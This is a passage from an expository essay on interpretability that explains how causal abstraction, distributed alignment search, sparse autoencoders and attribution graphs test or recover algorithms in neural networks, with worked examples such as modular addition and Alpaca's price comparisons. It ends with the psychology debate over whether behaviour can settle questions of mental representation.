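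Copying activations has two practical advantages over choosing new values. The researcher doesn't need to know which numbers represent "same", because they come from the source run. Each group of copied activations is also one that the network produces for some input.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. With 16 possible inputs, there are 256 ways to choose a base and a source for swapping B₁. Every swap leaves d and e each equal to 0 or 1, and the network answers correctly for all four combinations, so the IIA is 100%. If the base and source were always the same input, the swap would change nothing, and the IIA would only measure how often the network and the algorithm give the same output without an intervention.

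### Rotating the activations

Trained networks rarely give each variable its own units. Gradient descent doesn't require this, because a later layer can separate variables that an earlier one has mixed. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network with two hidden units that computes AND, which is true only if both inputs are 1. The first layer treats the two inputs as a point on a graph and rotates it by 20 degrees, so each unit holds a mixture of both inputs. The network answers true if the two units add up to more than 1.8.

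| | First unit | Second unit | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 0, 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | false |
| Source: 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | true |
| Base with the first unit from the source | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.54 | false |
| Base with the first rotated coordinate from the source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | true |

Replacing the base's first input with the source's should make the answer true. Copying the first unit doesn't do this, because that unit holds only part of the information about the first input. But if we undo the rotation, the activations become (0, 1) for the base and (1, 1) for the source. Copying the first coordinate now gives (1, 1), and rotating back gives the activations in the last row. So the network was running the algorithm, and the first test failed to detect it because it treated each unit as a variable.

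In this example, we know the right rotation from the weights. For a trained network, Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search, or DAS, which learns the rotation by gradient descent. Researchers choose a layer and decide how many rotated coordinates to assign to each variable of the algorithm. The program then repeats these steps for many pairs of inputs:

1. Run the network on the base and the source, and rotate the activations of the chosen layer in both runs.
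2. Copy the coordinates assigned to the variable from the source to the base.
3. Rotate the result back and finish the base run.
4. Work out what the algorithm would answer after the matching swap, and adjust the rotation to make that answer more likely.

The network's weights stay fixed. A rotation is a limited kind of translation, since each new coordinate is only a weighted sum of the old ones. Translations need some limit like this, because otherwise almost any network would count as running any algorithm that solves its task.

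Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested DAS on a network they had trained on hierarchical equality. The objects were random lists of numbers, and the network answered perfectly even for objects it wasn't trained on. In the network's first hidden layer, DAS found a rotation with an IIA of 100% for the algorithm that performs both checks. The best result without a rotation was 73%. They also used DAS to test an algorithm whose only intermediate variable was the identity of the first object. It also solves the task, but its IIA never rose much above 50%, the level of chance. These scores come from the pairs used to learn the rotations, so they don't measure how well the rotations work on new pairs.

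An algorithm whose only intermediate variable is the first check reached 99%. It is consistent with the two-check algorithm because it describes the same process in less detail, leaving the second check to the final step.

Because DAS searches for a rotation that passes the test, it might find a match that reveals little about the network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues therefore ran it on untrained networks with random weights, which performed at chance on the task. DAS couldn't raise the IIA in small networks, but it could in networks whose hidden layers were orders of magnitude larger than their 16-number input, since these contain many more random patterns that DAS can use.

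*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that first fits a hypothesis about how a network encodes the parts of a sequence, then uses the fitted encoding to replace individual parts. The encoding is therefore not trained to make the replacements succeed. In networks that manipulate sequences of letters, the replacements almost always had the predicted effects.

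### Comparing prices in Alpaca

The first networks analysed this way were small or trained for one task. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the approach to Alpaca, an existing language model with 7 billion parameters, trained to follow instructions. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, credits their work with making interchange interventions practical beyond small, controlled settings.

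Each prompt gave Alpaca two amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, followed by the price of an item, such as 3.50 dollars. Alpaca had to say yes if the price was between the two amounts and no otherwise. All the amounts were below 10 dollars. The two limits were between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars apart because Alpaca made too many mistakes when the gap was smaller or larger. With gaps in this range, it was right 85% of the time.

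Wu and colleagues compared four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly. They used a version of DAS that also learns how many coordinates each variable needs, and searched seven of the model's 32 layers. As a baseline, they measured the IIA with random rotations.

| Algorithm | Intermediate variables | Best IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
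| Both limits | Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint | The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Interval | The two limits, stored as one variable | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

Suppose the base has limits of 2 and 6 dollars and a price of 1 dollar, so the answer is no, while the source has a price above its lower limit. If the base takes the source's value for the variable "above the lower limit", the algorithm's answer for the base becomes yes, because 1 dollar is also below 6 dollars. After swaps like this, Alpaca gave the predicted answer 90% of the time. This is higher than its accuracy on the task, which can happen because a swap sometimes puts the model in a better state than it would have computed itself.

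The results favour the two algorithms that check the price against the limits. Their variables also appeared in specific places, first around layer 10 soon after the price, and later at the last token before the answer. The midpoint and interval algorithms scored about 0.7 in many places, which is only about 0.1 above the random baseline.

Wu and colleagues then checked whether the rotations still worked under new conditions. A rotation learned with limits of 5.49 and 8.49 dollars had an IIA of 0.94, and 0.95 when the limits were changed to 2.51 and 5.51 dollars. Adding irrelevant text before the instruction, or asking for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no", lowered the best score for the two-limit algorithm from 0.86 to 0.83. The same search on an untrained network of the same design reached 69%, barely more than the 66% from always giving the most common answer. Unlike the rotations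 for Alpaca, those for the untrained network scored 0% on all the checks.

Researchers have since used DAS to study many other tasks, including pronouns in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) and grammar across languages in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026). *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) is the closest to the price study. It examined quantities with units and found that differences between the numbers and between the units each affect the models' decisions. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) concluded that the language model Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

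### What the score supports

An IIA of 100% over all the relevant inputs means the algorithm correctly predicts the network's output after every matched intervention. Wu and colleagues think this justifies claiming to have found a correct causal structure, though perhaps not the only one.

The variable may still not represent what its label suggests. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, such as "car" in place of "taxi". DAS found a variable with an IIA of 100% for whether the first word implies the second. But a second rotation split this variable almost perfectly into separate representations of the two words, so the network had apparently stored the words rather than the relation between them. By contrast, when they tried to extract the first object's identity from the "same" variable in the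 hierarchical equality network, the score was at chance.

Networks with complex tasks are unlikely to get perfect scores, partly because they make mistakes. An algorithm that always answers correctly will usually score below 100% on a network that is right 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues point out that an algorithm could still reach 100% by reproducing the network's errors, as the uncleared carry counter reproduces the student's wrong sums. On 1,000 examples that Alpaca got wrong, the IIA for the two-limit algorithm was still 0.71, which suggests that the model often uses the same variables even when its answer is wrong.

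Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that a simple algorithm can explain a network better than one that reproduces all its errors. Suppose a network almost always follows the three-step algorithm, but one mismatched pair produces the activations that matching pairs normally produce. With the simple algorithm, we can explain the network's wrong answer by saying that it misrepresents this pair as "same". An algorithm with the exception built in would describe the network more accurately, but would treat the mistake as another rule.

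A middling score is harder to interpret because it is an average and doesn't show where the algorithm fails. An IIA of 0.78 could mean that the algorithm is roughly right for every input, or that it is exactly right for some and wrong for others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) found a case of the second kind in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They trained a small language model to evaluate the formula "(P and Q) or R", and DAS located what seemed to be the final answer at an early position, with an IIA of about 0.78. They then grouped the inputs by whether swaps between them worked. Swaps succeeded within a large group in which "P and Q" was nearly always false. When "P and Q" is false, the answer is R, so activations that track only R seem to hold the final answer. They then treated "P and Q" as a separate variable and repeated the procedure, which led them to the full set of steps.

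High scores can also come from combining unrelated directions in activation space. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) call these combinations parasite features. They imagine a language model with two units. One makes the next verb singular (−1) or plural (+1). The other registers whether the subject is a man (−3) or a woman (+3) but has no effect on anything.

| | Gender unit | Verb unit | Average | Verb |
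|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "The man next to the counter" | −3 | −1 | −2 | is |
| Source: "The woman next to the counter" | 3 | −1 | 1 | is |
| Base with the average from the source | 0 | 2 | 1 | are |

A 45-degree rotation gives one coordinate proportional to the average of the two units and another proportional to their difference. Copying the first coordinate raises both units by 3, which makes the verb plural. A researcher who swapped only between men and women would see the subject's gender control the verb, which it never does in the model's ordinary runs. The researcher could catch this mistake by checking the ordinary outputs, since the model never writes "the woman are". But Sutter and colleagues also found parasite features in trained language models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using translations only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that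 matching the network under intervention is necessary for an algorithm to be a faithful account of it, but not sufficient.

A low score doesn't prove that the algorithm is absent either. Researchers may have searched the wrong layer, or the network may encode the variable in a way that no rotation reveals. In 2024, Róbert Csordás and colleagues found such an encoding in small networks trained to repeat sequences. The networks used the direction of their activations to store which symbol had appeared and the size to store its position.

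Tests on new kinds of input help guard against accidental matches. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that Huang and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the price task with amounts in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Finding the algorithm's variables inside the model helped predict when it would answer these unfamiliar versions correctly. Roughly, it succeeded when its activations represented the new price as another case of the comparison it had already learned.

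## Finding a candidate algorithm when none is known

Causal abstraction can only test an algorithm that someone has already proposed. Researchers could easily think of several ways to compare a price with two limits, but they have no candidates for most of what language models do. He and colleagues attribute this to the fact that people usually train networks for tasks nobody has an algorithm for. If programmers knew the steps for telling a cat from a dog, they could write them down and skip the training. Researchers who examine the trained network therefore don't know what to look for.

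Neuroscientists studying dopamine had a candidate algorithm to look for, temporal-difference learning. Whittington and Dorrell (2026) note in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* that many other successes in neuroscience also involve simple, well-defined algorithms. For example, an animal's brain only has to add up its turns to keep track of its heading, but nobody has described vision or language that precisely.

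The procedure a person would use can also be the wrong one to look for in a model. A person decodes a simple cipher by replacing each letter according to a rule, so a researcher might search a language model for a circuit that does the same. Research cited by He and colleagues recommends starting from the model's training instead. The model learned to predict likely text, so its answers may depend on which words are probable as well as on the cipher's rule.

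In 2024, Davies and Khakzar wrote that, to their knowledge, every circuit found in a real-world language model had required researchers to fully describe the algorithm in advance. They did not count small models trained for such studies. This kind of search can confirm a guess, but it can't find an algorithm that nobody has thought of.

The best-known circuit of this period comes from GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". The obvious procedure is to find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and give the other. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads, which are parts of a layer that copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some heads detect the repeated name, some suppress it, and others copy the remaining name to the output. *Agentic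 Large Language Models* (2026) still describes this study as the standard for tracing a circuit by hand, but adds that this is too laborious for the largest models.

Automated circuit discovery reduces the labour. A program removes one connection at a time and leaves it out if the output hardly changes. Researchers supply a task and example inputs, but no list of steps. The result is a wiring diagram, and researchers still have to work out what its parts do. They can get this wrong even when they have the right parts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) recounts a study that gave GPT-2 sentences on which the three-step procedure for names should fail. The circuit still worked, and the model used all the same heads, with some extra connections. The three steps were therefore at best an incomplete account of what those heads do.

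### A network that adds on a clock

The clearest case in which researchers did recover an unexpected algorithm is a small network that does clock arithmetic. On a 12-hour dial, 9 + 5 is 2. One way to work this out is with angles:

1. Convert each number to an angle, at 30° per hour. Nine is 270° and five is 150°.
2. Add the angles to get 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°.
3. Convert back. The hand is at 60°, so the answer is 2.

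A network can carry out these steps without storing angles. It can store the position of the tip of the hand, using the cosine for how far up it is and the sine for how far right. For 9 o'clock these are 0 and −1, and for 5 o'clock they are −0.87 and 0.5. Two identities from school trigonometry then give the position for the sum:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b
sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

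For 9 + 5, the cosine is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the sine is (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the coordinates of 2 o'clock. To choose an answer, the network gives each number c on the dial a score:

cos(a + b − c) = cos(a + b) cos c + sin(a + b) sin c

The right answer, 2 o'clock, has the highest score, 1. Its neighbours, 1 and 3 o'clock, each score 0.87, and 8 o'clock, on the opposite side, scores −1.

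Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reported this algorithm in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Their dial had 113 numbers, from 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 was 37. The network had one layer, with four attention heads followed by 512 units. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all of these correctly but did badly on the rest, which suggests that it had memorised them. It became almost perfect on pairs it had never seen only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

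With 113 numbers on the dial, neighbours are only about 3° apart, so a wrong answer next to the right one would score 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1. The network avoids this problem by using five dials at once. Increasing a number by 1 moves the hand 14 marks on one dial and 35, 41, 42 and 52 marks on the others. The right answer scores 1 on every dial, for a total of 5. Its neighbour scores 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, for a total of about −2 if all the dials count equally.

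The first clue was that the activations rose and fell at regular intervals as the input numbers increased. Nanda and colleagues analysed this pattern with a Fourier transform, which breaks it down into waves of different frequencies. In the weights that encode the input numbers, only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies had substantial strength, and the rest of the network used only 5 of those. Nanda and colleagues expected a memorised table to be spread over many frequencies.

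They then followed the calculation through the network. The weights connecting the 512 units to the 113 possible answers reduced to ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each dial. Along the matching directions, the units' activations closely followed cos(a + b) and sin(a + b), which explained 93% to 98% of the variation. Of the 512 units, 433 mostly followed a simple formula for a single dial.

Finally, they intervened on the network and measured its loss, the error that training reduces. Guessing at random among 113 answers would give a loss of about 4.7.

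| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 units' activations with the formulas | 3% higher |
| Remove everything from the output except the five dials | 70% lower |
| Remove the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five dials also made the loss much higher, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. These tests are strong evidence that the network depends on the proposed steps and on little else, although they are not interchange interventions.

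The algorithm also helped explain the delay in training. Nanda and colleagues needed a candidate algorithm to know what to measure, and with this one they could measure how well the network would do at each stage if it could use only the five dials. This measure was already improving well before the sudden jump in accuracy on new pairs. The network had been building the clock algorithm gradually, and the jump came as training removed what it had memorised.

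### Why known mathematics mattered

Few people would guess that a network adds by rotating hands on five dials. Nanda et al. noticed the regular pattern and could then work out the rest from known mathematics. Numbers that wrap around have a well-understood structure, the Fourier transform is the natural tool for studying it, and the identities are in textbooks. He et al. treat simple mathematical tasks like this as an exception, because researchers have some idea of the structure to expect.

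The wrong mathematical tool can make a network's algorithm look disordered. Networks also learn to multiply numbers that wrap around, but under the same Fourier transform they appeared to use every frequency, and earlier work suggested that their algorithm was different from the one for addition and less interpretable. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that the apparent disorder came from the ordinary transform, which orders numbers by size. That order suits addition but not multiplication.

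A dial with seven numbers shows the better order. Each number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, once we subtract sevens:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

To multiply 6 by 4, we can add their exponents, 3 and 4, to get 7. The exponents wrap around after six, so 7 becomes 1, and the answer is 3. Multiplying directly gives the same answer, since 24 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. When the researchers analysed the network with a transform based on these exponents, only a few frequencies remained. The network was multiplying by adding exponents in this way. The first analysis alone would have suggested that there was no simple algorithm to find.

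Other researchers found that a very different kind of network, an image generator trained to add numbers shown as pictures, also uses the trigonometric identities (*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, 2026). But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that in earlier studies, changing the training settings could produce a different circuit for the same task.

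Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took a great deal of manual effort, even though the network had a single layer and its task can be stated in one line. They suggest using what researchers learn in such simple settings to guide the search in more complex ones.

### Induction circuits

The induction circuit is the best example of this strategy. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found it in language models with two layers that contained only attention heads, which were small enough to analyse mathematically. The circuit continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. Davies and Khakzar give the example "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", in which "Dursley" consists of the tokens "Durs" and "ley". Two attention heads in different layers predict the missing "ley":

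1. The first head adds information about the previous token to each token. At "ley", it records that the previous token was "Durs".
2. At the final "Durs", the second head finds the earlier token that came after a "Durs", which is "ley", and makes the model more likely to produce it next.

The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including names the model has never seen, so it is not a memorised list of common phrases.

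Researchers could then look for this algorithm in larger models. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied 34 models and proposed that such heads are the main reason language models get better at predicting a text as they process more of it. In small models, switching off the heads greatly reduced this improvement. In large models, the evidence was mostly correlational. For example, the heads appeared at the same point in training as the improvement. The weights of large models were also too hard to analyse directly, so Olsson and colleagues had to identify the heads by their behaviour on repeated random text.

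Later work has added causal evidence from somewhat larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) switched off every induction head in three models while the models learned patterns in artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then did no better than chance, and the one with 3 billion did much worse than before. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. This shows that induction heads matter for learning this kind of pattern, but it doesn't show that they explain most of what large models learn from a text.

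Other parts of circuits recur too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes a comparison in GPT-2 Medium between the circuit for names and one for answering questions about coloured objects. The tasks have no wording in common, but the circuits shared about 78% of their most important heads. If models build many skills from a small set of operations, such as detecting a repetition or copying a token, researchers could assemble candidates for new tasks from operations they already know.

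### Features hidden in mixtures

Researchers can start with the network's activations and try to infer an algorithm from them. The simplest method is to take one unit and look at the inputs that activate it most. In image networks, researchers have used this method to find units that respond to curves. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how a single unit may respond to city names, date formats, pieces of computer code and people's names. Researchers call such units polysemantic. If one is active, we still know little about what the network is representing.

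*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) offers an explanation, based on tiny networks trained to store five features in two numbers. The networks stored only the two most important features when the features often occurred together, but could store all five when each was rare, by giving each one its own direction. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

Suppose the five directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72° apart. To read a feature, we measure how far the stored point lies along that feature's direction.

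| Features present | Reading for A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only A is present, the network can subtract 0.31 from each reading and set negative results to zero, which leaves only A's reading above zero. But when A and C are both present, B has the highest reading despite being absent. The scheme works only if such collisions are rare or the network can tolerate the mistakes. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units, so adding units makes room for far more features. Under this hypothesis, a unit looks polysemantic because many features have directions that partly involve it.

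A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It takes in the activations of one layer, which we can write as a vector x, and calculates the strength of each of a large number of possible features:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ holds the weights for feature i, and bᵢ sets a threshold. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild x by adding up the features' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its strength:

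x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

A sparse autoencoder is trained to rebuild x accurately while using few features at once. In the pentagon example, it would take in two numbers and produce five feature strengths, usually with at most one above zero. Unlike a probe, which can only find a property that a researcher has thought to test, it can find features that nobody specified in advance.

The rebuilt activations never match the originals exactly. In 2024, Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on one layer of its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and reported that they explained at least 65% of the variance in that layer's activations. The unexplained part could be noise or something the model uses.

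The features are also unlabeled, so a person or another language model has to look at the texts that activate a feature most and decide what they have in common. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet activated strongly on pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and mentions of it in many languages, and weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. When the researchers strengthened this feature, the model mentioned the bridge when answering unrelated questions.

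Davies and Khakzar think it is unclear how many of the millions of features are this easy to name. A label based on the examples that activate a feature most strongly may miss what the feature does when it activates weakly. Using language models both to label features and to check the labels can compound the models' errors. Intervening on a feature, as with the bridge feature, shows that the feature contributes to an output, but not that its label covers everything it does or that no other feature contributes as much. Researchers also have to label features again for each new model, layer or autoencoder, whereas they can reuse the same labelled examples to train new probes.

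### From features to steps

A list of features tells us what a network represents, but not how it gets from one representation to the next. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs to trace these steps for a single prompt. The method works roughly like this:

1. Train a network similar to a sparse autoencoder, called a transcoder, to predict what the units in each layer will output. Its features can then stand in for those units.
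2. Run the original model on the prompt. Record which features are active, and add a correction wherever the transcoder's prediction is wrong.
3. Hold the attention heads' choice of tokens fixed. Each feature's direct effect on a later feature is now a simple product of its strength and a weight, so a program can calculate all of these effects.
4. Remove the weak links, group features with similar meanings, and read the remaining paths from the prompt to the output.

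In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph had a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The path amounts to a two-step algorithm that finds the state and then its capital.

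Each stage of the method leaves something out. The corrections in step 2 make the graph's output match the model's, but they appear in the graph as uninterpreted errors. Step 3 takes the attention as given, so the graph doesn't explain why a head attended to one token rather than another. Removing weak links and grouping features takes judgement, so two people could draw different diagrams. Each graph covers only one prompt, so researchers need many graphs to learn whether the model follows the same steps for other states. The Anthropic group found the results satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

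Davies and Khakzar's observation from 2024 no longer strictly holds, since researchers can now draw an attribution graph without first writing down an algorithm. But they still choose the prompt, and a question about the state containing Dallas obviously suggests a two-step algorithm. They also still have to recognise the algorithm in the finished graph, which would be much harder if the model's method were as unfamiliar as adding on five dials.

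Some researchers look for larger patterns among the features instead. In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) grouped sparse autoencoder features from the language model families Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 by which tasks activated them. They settled on 270 groups and gave each a description, such as "Contradiction Analysis". The descriptions were better than several simpler methods at predicting which new examples would activate a group, and intervening on the groups changed the models' outputs in ways that fitted the descriptions.

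A map like this could help researchers decide where to look, but it is not yet a cognitive model. We can know that a group of features is active when a model handles contradictions without knowing how the model detects one. Sun and colleagues also took their list of abilities from existing research, so people's ideas about cognition shaped the map even though the features came from the network. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) similarly argue that most studies in the field locate features, find circuits or separate mixed units, and that these fragments don't add up to a full account of a network.

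### How hard the search is

Even finding the right part of a network may take too long. The 512 units in the modular addition network can form about 10¹⁵⁴ different subsets, far more than any computer could check one by one. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked whether there are faster ways to search. They studied multilayer perceptrons, which are networks made of plain layers of units and are also part of most language models.

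One of their problems is to find a circuit of at most a given size that produces the same output as the whole network on one input. They proved that this problem is NP-complete. We can easily check a proposed circuit by running it. But on the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, no method can find one in every case in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. Trying every subset of units takes time that doubles with each added unit.

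Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input is even harder, because just checking a proposed circuit can take too long. The problem remains hard when the network has only a few layers, or when the circuit only needs to be close to the smallest possible size, which no fast method can guarantee either. Adolfi and colleagues found similar barriers to choosing which units to switch off or patch to change an output.

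One easier problem is to find units that respond to every example of a concept and to none of a set of other inputs. Another is to find a circuit that reproduces the output and contains at least one unit it needs to do so. Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit quasi-minimal, and it may include any number of unnecessary units. They think removing connections one at a time, as automated circuit discovery does, is well suited to finding these circuits. That would explain why the circuits it finds are often larger than necessary.

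*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a tiny network to show how this can happen. The network has two binary inputs and six parts, and it outputs 1 if an odd number of its parts output 1.

| Part | What it gives |
|---|---|
| 1 | The second input |
| 2 and 3 | The first input |
| 4 and 5 | 1 if the inputs differ, otherwise 0 |
| 6 | Always 0 |

Parts 2 and 3 cancel each other out, as do parts 4 and 5, so the network's output is always the second input. A program that removes one part at a time can drop part 6. After that, removing any single part changes the output, so the program stops with five parts, even though part 1 would be enough on its own. It would have to try removing several parts at once to discover this, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parts.

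Hadad and colleagues also developed methods that prove a circuit agrees with an image network on every input within a small range around each example. Circuits found by testing individual examples could fail after tiny changes to the input. But proving agreement requires more computation for each check. For a network with 1,000 parts, finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes about 10 checks, while ensuring that no single part can be removed may take up to about a million.

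These hardness results concern the worst case. They rule out a method that is fast for every network, but the networks people train could be easier. Many scheduling and circuit-design problems are NP-complete, and engineers still solve large examples with software. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could translate some of their circuit problems into a form this software can handle. They also accept that training might give networks a helpful structure, such as many circuits that do the same job, which would make a search likely to find one.

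But they think the evidence so far is against this. Existing methods often miss parts that matter, keep parts that don't, or give different results when researchers change the settings. We would expect these failures if the problem were hard in practice too. But they could also have another cause, such as treating polysemantic units as if each had a single function, so they aren't conclusive evidence that trained networks are hard to search.

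A cognitive model doesn't require the smallest possible circuit. Nanda and colleagues noticed a regular pattern and knew which mathematics produces it, and they never searched through subsets of the 512 units. The hardness results don't limit this kind of recognition, but it depends on someone already knowing the right mathematics. For a task like continuing a story, nobody yet knows what that would be.

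## Why several algorithms can fit the same network

When an algorithm passes the tests on a network, a different algorithm might pass them too. Psychologists ran into this problem in the 1970s, when they disagreed about how people store mental images. Kosslyn and others held that people store an image in a form much like a picture, while Pylyshyn and others held that people store abstract statements, such as "the letter R has a loop at the top right of its upright stroke". *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (Anderson, 1978) argued that psychologists could not settle the question by observing behaviour alone.

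Anderson discusses an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard in which people saw a tilted letter and judged whether it was normal or a mirror image. The further the letter was from upright, the longer they took. This is easy to explain with the picture theory, in which people turn the mental picture until it is upright and then compare it with the letter they remember. If each step turns the picture by 30°, a letter tilted by 120° needs four steps.

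But someone with no mental picture could take just as long. Suppose they store statements about the letter's lines, plus one that gives the whole letter's tilt as 120°. Each step subtracts 30° from that number, so they also need four steps. If a step takes equally long in both theories, the theories predict the same answers and response times.

Whether people store the tilt in a picture or as a number, the theory has to assume that they change it gradually. This may seem contrived for a number, since they could subtract 120 degrees at once, but Anderson argues that nothing about pictures requires small steps either. The response times are therefore evidence for a representation combined with a process, not for the representation alone.

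He also proved that this kind of imitation is possible in general. Let f be a translation from pictures to descriptions that keeps every distinction the pictures make, and let T be an operation on pictures, such as turning them by 30°. A mind that stores descriptions can imitate T with

T* = f · T · f⁻¹

Going from right to left means translating the description back into a picture, turning the picture, and translating the result into a description. This procedure only proves that an imitation exists, and there is often a simpler way to do it, such as subtracting 30 from the tilt.

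To match the response times as well, the imitation may have to do all three operations in the time the original takes for one. Anderson allows this because psychologists knew too little about the brain to rule it out. Hayes-Roth objected the same year, in *Distinguishing theories of representation* (1978), that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusion and that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively. The weakest part of Anderson's argument seems to be the free choice of process. If psychologists knew which operations are basic and how fast they run, they could reject many imitations. Pylyshyn wanted this knowledge about the functional architecture, but it is hard to get.

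Anderson still saw value in modelling. He thought a model that explained all the known results on imagery would be worth more than an answer to whether mental images are pictures or statements. A model can be wrong even if it has many equivalents, and evidence against it counts against all of them.

### One at a time or all at once

The steps of a process can be as hard to determine as its representations. In Sternberg's memory experiment, response times increased linearly with the number of digits on the list, which he took as evidence that people check the digits one by one. *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* (Townsend, 1990) explains why a linear increase does not by itself show that people check the digits this way.

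Suppose one check takes 40 milliseconds on average and the time varies randomly, with an exponential distribution to keep the mathematics simple. The table gives the average time, in milliseconds, to check the whole list in each of three ways.

| Digits | One at a time | All at once, sharing a fixed capacity | All at once, each at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 80 | 80 | 60 |
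| 4 | 160 | 160 | 83 |
| 6 | 240 | 240 | 98 |

When every check runs at full speed, the total time still rises with each added digit, because the search lasts as long as the slowest check. But it rises by less each time, so Sternberg could rule this version out. He could not rule out checks that share a fixed capacity. With four digits, each check runs at a quarter of its full speed, and it takes 40 milliseconds on average for one of the four to finish. The other three then speed up, and the next one finishes after another 40 milliseconds on average. The total time therefore rises in the same straight line as in a search that checks one digit at a time.

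Townsend complains that many psychologists went on treating a straight line as proof of one-by-one search long after the flaw was known. He recommends other experiments, such as slowing the parts of a task separately and together. Suppose a task has two parts that take 100 milliseconds each, and researchers can slow either part to 150. If the parts run one after the other, the total is 200 milliseconds, then 250 with one part slowed and 300 with both. If they run at the same time and both have to finish, the total is 100 milliseconds, then 150 with one part slowed and still 150 with both. This test assumes that researchers can slow one part without affecting the other. Townsend advises combining several methods because each depends on its own assumptions.

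So two models that mimic each other in one experiment may make different predictions in the next. Anderson's argument is harder to answer because it covers all behaviour. He made an exception for decisive physiological data. He wrote that the question would seem to be settled if we could open the brain and watch it work on pictures or on statements, but he thought neuroscientists were unlikely to obtain such data. Researchers who study artificial networks can record every activation and change any of them.

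### What full access leaves open

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether this access is enough to single out one explanation. They borrowed the term "identifiability" from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one set of parameter values. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if the evidence and the criteria in use single it out. They count two explanations as incompatible if they describe the same behaviour at the same level of detail but propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

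One study trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, so a program could check every possible circuit.

A simpler network shows how one set of activations can support two algorithms. It has two inputs, A and B, and two units whose activations are A − B + 1 and B − A + 1.

| A, B | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | XOR |
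|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

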